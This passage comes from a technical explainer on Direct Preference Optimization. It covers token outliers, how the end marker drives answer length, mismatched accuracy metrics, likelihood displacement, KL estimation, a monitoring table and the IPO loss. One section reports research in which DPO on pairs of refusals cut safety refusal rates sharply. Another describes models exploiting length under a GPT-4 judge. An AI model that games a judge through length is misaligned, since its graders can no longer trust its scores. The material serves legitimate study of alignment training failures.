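| Whitespace, mostly newlines | 156 (5.4%) | 200 (19.7%) |
| Numbers | 69 (2.4%) | 38 (3.7%) |
| Special tokens | 46 (1.6%) | 37 (3.6%) |
| Other symbols | 18 (0.6%) | 24 (2.4%) |

The "subword fragments" row of the Mistral table also includes complete words such as "powerful" and "personality", because the table has no separate category for content words. The row therefore doesn't show that DPO mainly suppresses pieces of words. The OLMo table separates the two categories, listing 362 content words and 92 fragments. When these are combined, the models look fairly similar.

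The percentages don't show which kinds of token DPO is most likely to suppress, because the tables give no base rates. For example, "the" accounts for 77 of Mistral's outliers. It makes up about one word in twenty in English prose, so it probably appears around 2,000 times in a sample of 58,655 tokens. About 4% of those occurrences would then be outliers, slightly below the 4.9% for all tokens.

Each response has only one end marker, which allows a rough estimate of how often that marker is an outlier. In each model, all the special-token outliers are a single token, which is the end-of-text token in OLMo and presumably its equivalent in Mistral. If responses average 200 to 400 tokens, the OLMo sample contains 138 to 276 responses, so 13–27% of its end markers are outliers, compared with 1.8% of all tokens. The same calculation for Mistral gives 16–31%, compared with 4.9%. The end marker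 is therefore several times more likely than the average token to be an outlier in both models, even though it makes up only a small part of the outliers.

Newlines also seem over-represented among OLMo's outliers, where they account for 197. Even if every response had 20 line breaks, about 5% of those line breaks would be outliers. Newlines are also the most common outlier after training with SimPO, at 139 out of 440, so the cause is probably not specific to the DPO loss. A newline starts a new paragraph or list item, so these outliers may reflect a change in formatting. The tables don't show whether judges preferred the new format.

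### The end marker and answer length

The three possibilities are easiest to tell apart for the end marker, because its effect is easy to see. It was the most suppressed common token in the models that Liu and colleagues trained from Mistral, and answers generally became longer as its probability fell.

Suppose an answer has natural stopping points, such as the ends of paragraphs, and the reference model stops at each with probability 0.9. It will reach 1.1 stopping points on average (1/0.9). If training lowers the log-odds of stopping by 3, the probability falls to 0.31 and the average rises to 3.2, so the answers become almost three times as long.

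The token log-ratio for this change is only −1.07, so a threshold of −2 would miss it. The table shows the same kind of change for other values.

| Reference probability of stopping | Fall in log-odds | New probability | Token log-ratio | Average stopping points reached, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.31 | −1.07 | 1.1 → 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.047 | −2.35 | 2 → 21 |
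| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0004 | −7.70 | 1.1 → about 2,400 |

In the last row, the model almost never stops before it reaches the length limit. It keeps producing text long after the point where its training examples ended, which is likely to cause repetition. A developer can calculate the change in log-odds from the saved rows, and for the end marker it is a better guide than the log-ratio.

The DPO loss can lower the end marker simply because the chosen responses tend to be longer. Assume that the model stops with the same probability p at every stopping point, and that the chosen response ends at its k_w-th stopping point and the rejected one at its k_l-th. The part of the margin that comes from stopping and continuing is

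$$m_{\rm stop}=(k_w-k_l)\,\log\frac{1-p_\theta}{1-p_{\rm ref}}$$

If both responses have the same number of stopping points, the change cancels out, like the halved end marker in the example about the capital of Australia. If the chosen response has one more, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.31 adds 1.9 nats to the margin. Lowering p raises the margin on pairs where the chosen response is longer and reduces it where the chosen response is shorter, so consistently longer chosen responses are enough to push the end marker's probability down.

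This gain is at most 2.3 nats for each extra stopping point, even if the model never stopped, while the best margin for a pair with a 75% preference is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. Length can therefore supply only a small part of the margin when β is small, although the answers get longer. This fits the earlier finding by Rafailov and colleagues that length explains less of the response log-ratio under a looser KL budget.

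There is no such limit if the model learns to distinguish between endings, lowering the end marker's probability where bad answers stop and keeping it where good answers do. Some rejected answers do stop too early, and a developer would want the model to be less likely to stop there.

### What happens without a reference model

Liu and colleagues tested whether the reference model constrains the end marker's probability. They trained their Mistral model with three versions of the loss, each at its best β. The first was ordinary DPO. The second removed the reference model and used β log π_θ(y | x) as the reward. They prove that this version is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. The third used a reference model that saw only the answer, not the prompt.

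| Training | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Better response ranked first by the model's probabilities | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference model | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

DPO made the answers 75% longer, and training without a reference model made them more than three and a half times as long. The version without a reference had the best ranking accuracy but the lowest score of the three. Much of its ability to recognise better answers may have come from recognising longer ones.

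The starting point of training probably explains part of the difference. DPO's margin is zero before the first step, whatever the lengths of the responses. Without a reference model, the loss compares the log-probabilities of the two responses, and each token lowers a response's log-probability. A long chosen response therefore starts with a much lower log-probability than a short rejected one, and lowering the probability of stopping is an easy way to close the gap. The reference that never saw the prompt still removed this disadvantage, which would explain why its answers were almost as short as DPO's.

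They also measured the average log-probability of the end marker in chosen and rejected responses. Without a reference model, the marker's probabilities were more extreme than under DPO but differed less between chosen and rejected responses. The larger difference under DPO is evidence that its change to the end marker was partly learning, since a change that only made responses longer would lower the marker's probability everywhere. But these figures are averages over several values of β, so they don't show whether the difference remains at the smallest ones.

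In one example, the extra length was a long list of toppings and serving combinations that the model trained without a reference added to a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The list included khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant. The DPO model's answer was shorter and kept to the recipe, but it wrongly said that canjeero is also known as cannoli.

### A small preference for length, much longer answers

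Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied length in more detail in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on a dataset of dialogues and a dataset of Reddit summaries, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model.

The chosen responses were only 5–8% longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data on average, and longer still at smaller values of β, so the models did not simply copy the lengths of the preferred answers.

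To find out whether the extra length was useful, they changed the loss so that it subtracts α points of reward for every token in a response:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where |y| is the length of a response. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer starts training with a weight of 0.38 instead of the usual 0.5, and a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62. The model therefore learns more from pairs where the better answer is also the shorter one.

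The length penalty made the answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in how often GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's chosen answers. This win rate rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the steady win rate suggests that a good part of the extra length did not improve quality. Among models whose answers had about the same average length, those trained with a smaller β and a length penalty had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogues and almost 15% higher on summaries than those trained with β = 0.5. The model therefore learned something useful besides length when the KL penalty was weaker.

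The timing is also informative. On dialogues at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO produced answers almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked there, and after that only the length and the KL divergence kept growing. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues think that the ordinary model quickly learned to write longer answers and then failed to learn harder features of good answers. The early growth in length also means that a large fall in the end marker's probability may appear very early in a run.

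Another of their results needs more careful interpretation. Length had little or no relation to the implicit reward of the dataset's responses, but it explained 30–46% of the variation in the implicit reward of the models' own answers. They conclude that the models exploit length outside their training data.

Some of this correlation comes from the arithmetic link between length and the response log-ratio. On the model's own samples, each extra token adds to the implicit reward on average, because the reverse KL is never negative. In the dataset's responses, which other people or models wrote, the log-ratios can be positive or negative, so extra length need not raise the implicit reward. The increase in answer length is better evidence of length-seeking than the correlation.

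*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is inherently sensitive to length and reports that a corrected loss shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance, especially in reasoning. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, to look for a DPO model's most probable summaries. Five candidates raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though the judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour longer text.

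### Testing one token

Three tests together can show whether a particular token is an outlier because of learning, length-seeking or damage, though no single measurement can. The tests apply to any common outlier, and the end marker is a good one to start with.

The developer can first check whether the token's shift depends on response quality when length is nearly constant, by comparing its average log-ratio in the chosen and rejected responses of held-out pairs whose lengths differ by less than about 10%. If the end marker has fallen by 3 nats in the rejected responses and 0.5 in the chosen ones, the model has learned something about good and bad endings. If it has fallen by 2 nats in both, the change is unrelated to quality. Each response has only one end marker, so the test needs a few hundred pairs. If the log-ratios are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 nats, 400 pairs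 give a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference between the two averages.

The developer can also check pairs in which the chosen response is much shorter. If the model gives the longer, worse response a higher implicit reward in most of them, length is probably outweighing quality. If the outlier token is a content word or a number, the developer can copy the salary experiment by changing one fact in a correct answer and checking whether the log-ratio falls only at that fact.

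The developer next tests whether the shift affects what the model writes. Since the model's own samples rarely contain the suppressed token, the developer runs the reference model over them and looks for positions where the reference model would probably have produced it. For the end marker, the developer counts the places where the reference model gives stopping a probability above 0.5 and the trained model continues. If there are three such places per answer, the change is affecting nearly every answer. If there are almost none, a log-ratio of −10 in the held-out pairs has little effect on users.

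Finally, the developer can undo the change and see what happens to the answers. At each generation step, they run both models, give token j its reference probability and rescale the others so that the total is still one:

$$p'_j=\pi_{\rm ref}(j),\qquad p'_i=\pi_\theta(i)\,\frac{1-\pi_{\rm ref}(j)}{1-\pi_\theta(j)}\quad\text{for } i\neq j$$

They then generate answers to the same prompts with and without this correction and compare them, using a judge that accounts for length. The three explanations predict different results:

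| Test | Learning | Length-seeking | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar length | Token falls more in the worse response | Little difference | Little difference |
| The model's own answers | Avoids the reference model's mistakes | Continues past good stopping points | Repeats itself, or lacks words it needs |
| Restoring the token | Answers get worse | Answers get shorter and no worse | Answers recover |

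Restoring a token is an imperfect test because the reference probabilities may be unreliable once the trained model has written text that the reference model would never write. A developer can also restore the whole model gradually, using a formula from Qi and colleagues that multiplies every token log-ratio by a number a between 0 and 1 before the softmax. Setting a = 1 gives the trained model, and a = 0 gives the reference. If the answers are best at a = 0.5, the trained model has probably moved too far, because halving the log-ratio of every whole response turns the optimal policy for one β into the optimal policy for twice that β.

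Qi and colleagues also sampled the first tokens of an answer from the DPO model and the rest from the reference model. They report that this improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If switching to the reference model after the opening preserves the answer's quality, the later outliers were not necessary for it.

The same approach could show why Tulu 2 collapsed at β = 0.005. If restoring only the end marker made the collapsed model write normal answers again, that token would be the main cause. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, so their experiments show only a correlation between extreme tokens and collapse.

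## Reading the response-level signals during training

Testing a single token requires saved models and extra generation. Before running those tests, a developer usually has only the response-level averages that the training software logs every few steps: the loss, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the gap between those rewards, the log-probabilities of both responses, and an accuracy. None of these gives the log-ratio of an individual token, but some show how far the probabilities of whole responses have moved from the reference model's.

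### Loss and margin

DPO software commonly logs implicit rewards, which are response log-ratios multiplied by β. The same logged values can therefore describe very different models:

| Logged value | In nats at β = 0.1 | In nats at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward −0.5 | −5 | −100 |
| Rejected reward −1.5 | −15 | −300 |
| Reward margin 1.0 | 10 | 200 |

Both runs also have the same loss on this pair, 0.31. If the chosen response has 300 tokens, its average token log-ratio is −0.02 at β = 0.1 and −0.33 at β = 0.005. Dividing the logged rewards by β is the simplest way to spot runaway log-ratios across a sweep. The averages should come from a fixed set of held-out pairs, because a batch of long responses has lower log-probabilities than a batch of short ones.

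The validation loss is more useful when read alongside the accuracy. Suppose the model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly and all its margins have the same size. The lowest possible loss is then 0.56, at βm = 1.1. If the margins grow to βm = 3 on the correct pairs and −3 on the wrong ones, the loss rises to 0.80, above the 0.69 of an untrained model, while the accuracy stays at 75%. If the validation loss rises while the accuracy stays constant, the margins are larger than the labels justify.

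This check depends only on βm, so it can miss a margin m of hundreds of nats when β is small. With Tulu 2, for example, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, and the one from the β = 0.005 run was degenerate.

### Two accuracies that come apart

Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward (a positive margin). This is the accuracy that DPO software usually logs. Policy ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Liu and colleagues measured both on the UltraFeedback validation set, and the table shows them in percent next to the AlpacaEval 2 scores.

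| β | Mistral, implicit reward | Mistral, policy | Mistral, score | Tulu 2, implicit reward | Tulu 2, policy | Tulu 2, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0 | 43.5 | 7.57 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.03 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 13.29 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.06 | 76.6 | 53.6 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.25 | 75.8 | 60.5 | 7.86 |
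| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.36 | 75.0 | 68.0 | degenerate |

Neither implicit reward accuracy nor policy accuracy is a useful warning sign of overoptimisation. Mistral's accuracies are both highest at β = 0.005, where its score dropped by almost four points. At the same β, Tulu 2 could no longer write usable answers, yet its implicit reward still ranked 75.0% of pairs correctly, only 2.8 points below its best, and its policy accuracy was the highest of all its runs.

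Preference accuracy can miss token-level overoptimisation, partly because it uses only the sign of the margin, so a margin of 0.1 nats counts as much as one of 400. The model also scores text that others wrote, so each prediction follows a sensible beginning and the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

Low accuracy can still be informative. Im and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with an extra loss term on the chosen responses. After training, its implicit reward ranked only 37.7% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, and its AlpacaEval 2 score had fallen from 18.8 to 4.1.

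Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, explain why the two accuracies differ. Let c be the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response:

$$c=\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly when the margin is above zero, but the policy does so only when the margin exceeds c, which means the loss on the pair is below −log σ(βc).

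Large values of c are common because every extra token lowers a response's probability. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and the average token log-probability is −0.5, c is 50 nats. At β = 0.1, the policy ranks the chosen response higher only once βm exceeds 5, where the loss on that pair is below 0.007. The DPO gradient is already close to zero at βm = 4, so few such pairs get that far. At β = 0.005, the loss only has to fall below 0.58. This is why policy accuracy rises so steeply in the table as β falls.

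Policy accuracy partly depends on response length. On one validation set, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 54% after dividing each log-probability by the response's length.

Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness to see how often DPO corrects a wrong ranking. At the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

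They then compared policy accuracy with the quality of 500 generated answers, using GPT-4 as the judge. Early in training, accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, the win rate fell even though accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. The same reversal appeared across nine models in which they varied the reference model's influence. The experiments used one dataset and prompts from the training data, but the results match Liu's at small β.

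### Likelihood displacement

In many DPO runs, the log-probability of the chosen responses goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement when it happens as the loss falls. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin et al. call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

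Earlier researchers had blamed small models, long responses or large datasets. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues asked each model whether it agreed with a statement, using prompts answerable with a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on just one prompt per run. The table gives the largest fall at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
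|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

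The size of the fall in the chosen response's log-probability doesn't indicate how harmful the fall is. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but to tokens such as lowercase "yes". "Sure" lost less, but some of its probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. A log of the chosen log-probability would therefore make the harmless case look worse. The results were similar with IPO and with models that had not been fine-tuned first.

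### How probability reaches the opposite answer

At each position, the network produces a hidden vector h, and each token z in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector W_z. The logit of z is the dot product W_z · h. The earlier calculation of how DPO moves a rare token assumed that each logit could change independently. In a real model, all the logits depend on the same h, so changing one changes others.

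For a pair of single tokens, the margin depends on h only through (W_w − W_l) · h. Gradient descent therefore moves h in the direction g = W_w − W_l, and a small step changes the log-probability of token z in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot g-\sum_k \pi_\theta(k)\,W_k\cdot g$$

The sum is the same for every token, so the tokens whose vectors have the largest dot products with g gain the most. The chosen token gains only if its dot product is above the average.

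In this example with made-up vectors of two numbers, the first number measures how strongly a token expresses denial, and the second measures how brief it is. "No" is the preferred token and "Never" is the rejected one, so g = (−0.5, 0.5), and h moves by 4g.

| Token | Vector | Dot product with g | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
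| Never | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The margin has grown by two nats, so "No" is now 133 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times. But the model will usually answer "Yes". "No" differs from "Never" partly because it expresses denial less strongly, and "Yes" goes further in that direction than either.

The example suggests why a weak KL penalty could make displacement worse. A smaller β lets the margin grow much further than two nats, and at 11 nats almost all the probability in the example would be on "Yes". This is an inference from the geometry, and a full model can also change in ways that separate the two tokens without making "Yes" more likely.

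### Which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues found that displacement also depends on how similar the hidden vectors of the two responses are. They treated hidden vectors as freely trainable, which is a simplification, and derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S_w and S_l are the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, then

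$$\mathrm{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score should mean a larger fall in the chosen response's probability, known as displacement. To test this, researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and trained a model on each subset. The ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement exactly. Training on high-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. The edit distance between the responses, which earlier work had proposed as a cause, did not predict displacement.

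The score also depends on length. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, the score would be n_w(n_l − n_w) for a chosen response of n_w tokens and a rejected one of n_l tokens. A pair with 200 chosen and 300 rejected tokens would score 20,000, and swapping the lengths would give −30,000. Real hidden vectors differ, but more than 99% of their dot products were positive in Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, so pairs with a longer rejected response tended to score higher. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version in their safety experiment.

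### When displacement does harm

That experiment trained two chat models for a single goal, refusing unsafe requests. For each request in a safety benchmark, each model wrote two answers, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model decided between two answers of the same kind. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. The rate fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

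For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training resembled the "No" over "Never" case. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. DPO on a different set of answers, with human labels and from a range of models, caused no displacement. The harm therefore depends on the pairs, and a developer can look for pairs of nearly equivalent answers as a warning sign before training.

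Later work generally confirms that displacement is common. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of the chosen response rises slowly and then falls, while that of the rejected response falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, with a marked decline in the chosen reward after about 1,000 steps. Comparing only the first and last values would miss the turning point.

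DPO raised the probabilities of the chosen responses with the low-CHES subsets and the human-labelled answers, so the claim in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero is too strong as a general rule.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability when the response wins more often in the data than the model predicts. The probability of a response that wins every comparison should therefore keep rising. In real runs it falls, probably because the response shares parameters with other responses, as in Razin's account.

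Answers can improve while the log-probability of the chosen responses falls. Rafailov and colleagues conclude from their scaling-law study that some decrease in likelihood is necessary for improvement in the usual setup.

Im and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B model improved from 18.8 to 21.7 on AlpacaEval 2 even though the chosen responses had become less likely. They attribute this to the fall in likelihood being concentrated on a few outlier tokens. But the model's average on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by 3.25 points, so the displacement may have done some harm.

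### The average log-ratio is not the KL divergence

People sometimes treat the average log-ratio on the preference data as the KL divergence in the RLHF objective, and are then puzzled when it is negative. A KL divergence can't be negative, but this average can. If the responses come from a distribution D, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell(y)]=\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})-\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

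Adding and subtracting log D(y) inside the average shows that the average log-ratio measures whether training has moved the model closer to the data than the reference model is. It is negative when the model has moved further away.

If D is the reference model, the first term is zero and the average is the negative of the forward KL. The average equals the reverse KL, which the RLHF objective penalises, only if D is the trained model.

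The earlier example shows how much these numbers can differ. Its answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and its only preference is for B over A.

| | Trained model at 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | Trained model at 0.23, 0.47, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Log-ratio of the chosen answer B | −0.41 | +0.44 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected answer A | −1.39 | −0.54 |
| Average over the pair | −0.90 | −0.05 |
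| Reverse KL | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Forward KL | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Both accuracies, like the loss, are identical for the two models, but the chosen log-ratio and the KL divergences tell them apart.

The chosen responses can stand in for the reference model's samples only if that model was fine-tuned on them. Liu and colleagues started from a Mistral model that had been fine-tuned on a different dataset, so the average log-ratio on their chosen responses is not a reliable estimate of minus the forward KL. Even when the reference model wrote both responses, the chosen ones are the better half of its samples, so their average log-ratio is probably higher than minus the forward KL. Averaging over both chosen and rejected responses avoids this bias if the dataset keeps every pair.

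### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

To estimate the reverse KL, a developer samples N responses from the trained model, scores each with both models and averages the response log-ratios:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim\pi_\theta$$

The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative when the true value is small. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the log-ratios divided by √N.

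In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the noise in KL estimates for a GPT-2 model that they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. The reverse KL was 6.76 nats. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, which implies about 3.6 nats for a single response. With 64 prompts the standard error would be 0.45 nats, so it would be hard to distinguish two checkpoints whose KL divergences differed by one nat. The spread is probably larger at a small β, where the log-ratios are larger.

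A better estimator replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{i,<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(v\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This helps in the earlier case of a token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.5 during training. The simple estimate at that step is 8.5 if the model samples the token and −0.7 if it doesn't, while the exact value is always 3.9. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased, never negative and at most as variable as the simple one. In their experiment it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. Scoring the samples already produces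 the logits the estimator needs.

Many reinforcement-learning libraries instead add e^(−ℓ) − 1 to each log-ratio ℓ so that no term is negative. This correction is a poor choice for a model with heavily suppressed outputs. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 5% and training has lowered it by ten nats. The trained model will then produce that response about once in 440,000 samples. Almost every estimate will miss the response and be 0.05 too low, and the rare estimate that includes it will contain a term of about 22,000.

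In the film-review experiment, this estimator gave 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the low value to numerical instability, but missing responses of this kind could also explain it.

The forward KL takes less compute to track because the developer saves a few hundred samples from the reference model once and scores them with each new checkpoint, again using the exact divergence at every position. The forward KL also detects suppressed tokens, which barely affect the reverse KL. Both divergences are sums over tokens and grow with length, so it helps to divide them by the number of tokens before comparing them.

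### A monitoring table

The KL divergence at which a model starts to get worse varies between reward models and datasets. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and its peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) depends on the fitted constants a and b. A developer has to find the peak by comparing the KL divergence with the win rate.

The thresholds marked "suggested" in the table are rules of thumb that no cited study has tested. The limit of −0.3 nats per token comes from Im's Mistral model, which averaged −0.296 over all tokens and still improved on AlpacaEval 2. The limit on the ratio of the two divergences comes from the earlier 110-nat example, where the divergences were nearly equal for small shifts but differed about ninefold for large cuts.

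| Signal | How to compute it | Bad reading | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Average of −log σ(βm) on held-out pairs | Above 0.69 with accuracy well above 50% (suggested) | Huge margins at small β, and worse answers |
| Margin in nats | Logged reward margin divided by β | Above 4/β, or twice as large on training pairs as on held-out ones (suggested) | Which tokens moved, and whether both responses became less likely |
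| Chosen log-ratio per token | Chosen reward divided by β and by length | Below −0.3 (suggested) | Where the probability went |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive margin | Near or below 50% | The size of the log-ratios, and collapse |
| Policy ranking accuracy | Share of pairs with the chosen response more probable | Rising while the win rate falls | Answer quality; it also depends on length |
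| Reverse KL | Exact next-token KL along the model's own samples | Doubles with no gain in win rate (suggested) | Suppressed tokens |
| Forward KL | Exact next-token KL along saved reference samples | More than three times the reverse KL per token (suggested) | Changes in text that the reference model rarely writes |
| Answer length | Average number of tokens in the model's samples | More than twice the starting model's (suggested) | Whether the extra text is useful |

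The loss, the margin, the chosen log-ratio and the two accuracies need only forward passes over held-out pairs, so a developer can record them every few hundred steps. The reverse KL and the answer length require generating answers at each checkpoint. The same answers can be used to measure the win rate, which none of the other signals can replace. Several of these checkpoints should fall early in the first pass through the data, when weakly constrained models often peak.

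## Changing the loss when log-ratios run away

When log-ratios keep growing but answers stop improving, a developer can raise β, lower the learning rate or keep an earlier checkpoint. If none of these produces a good model, the next option is to change the loss. Several alternatives use the same preference pairs and log-probabilities as DPO, so they need no extra forward passes and only a few new lines of code.

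These losses depend on a response's total log-ratio, so like plain DPO they push equally on every token log-ratio in the response. They can limit how far the total rises or falls, but they cannot control its distribution across tokens.

### IPO: a fixed target for the margin

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) traces DPO's overfitting to the way it turns preferences into rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising the share of judges who prefer a response from 95% to 98% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 72%. When all the labels favour one response, the reward has no limit, so the KL penalty does not affect the optimum, whatever its weight.

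They also suggest why ordinary RLHF is less prone to this problem. Developers regularise its separate reward model, which keeps rewards finite even when the labels are one-sided. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the winning probability itself as the reward. A response's reward is the share of comparisons it would win against responses drawn from the data, which lies between 0 and 1. The rewards of two responses therefore differ by at most 1, and with τ as the KL coefficient, the optimal policy shifts their log-odds by at most 1/τ. The loss for one pair is

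$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm IPO}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The factor of ½ in the target comes from counting each pair in both orders. The derivation sets a target of 1/τ when the first response won and 0 when it lost. Swapping the responses changes the sign of the margin, so the two terms add up to

$$\left(m-\frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2+(-m)^2=2\left(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2+\text{constant}$$

If a share q of judges prefer the chosen response, the best margin is (2q − 1)/(2τ). The table compares this with DPO's best margin, in nats.

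| Share who prefer the chosen response | DPO, β = 0.01 | IPO, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 110 | 25 |
| 95% | 294 | 45 |
| 100% | no limit | 50 |

The last row matters most because most preference data are one-sided. Developers should check how their training software defines the coefficient β, because definitions differ. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the loss as (βm − 1)² in their scaling-law study, which puts the target for m at 1/β, while *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) puts it at 1/(2β). With β = 0.01, the target is 100 nats in the first version and 50 in the second.

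IPO's finite target margin can still come from a few tokens. At τ = 0.01 the target is 50 nats, so five rejected tokens that fall by 10 nats each are enough to bring the loss to zero. The target is also the same for short and long responses. In the example about the capital of Australia, the probability of "Canberra" can hardly rise, so "Sydney" would have to fall by 49 nats. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and the probability of "Sydney" would only fall from 0.40 to about 0.005.

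*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the odds between the two responses, but not how far either moves from the reference model. Likelihood displacement can therefore still occur, and Razin and colleagues observed it with both IPO and DPO.

A large τ can also leave some pairs ranked wrongly. Chen and colleagues show that IPO can make the policy rank every pair correctly only if the target exceeds the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response. When the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, those log-odds can be tens of nats, so a target of 5 would leave the rejected response far more probable.

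Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small illustrative problems, so the evidence from language models comes mainly from the scaling-law study, where IPO reduced overoptimisation but did not always prevent it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* says IPO resolves DPO's overoptimisation, but that claim is too strong.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

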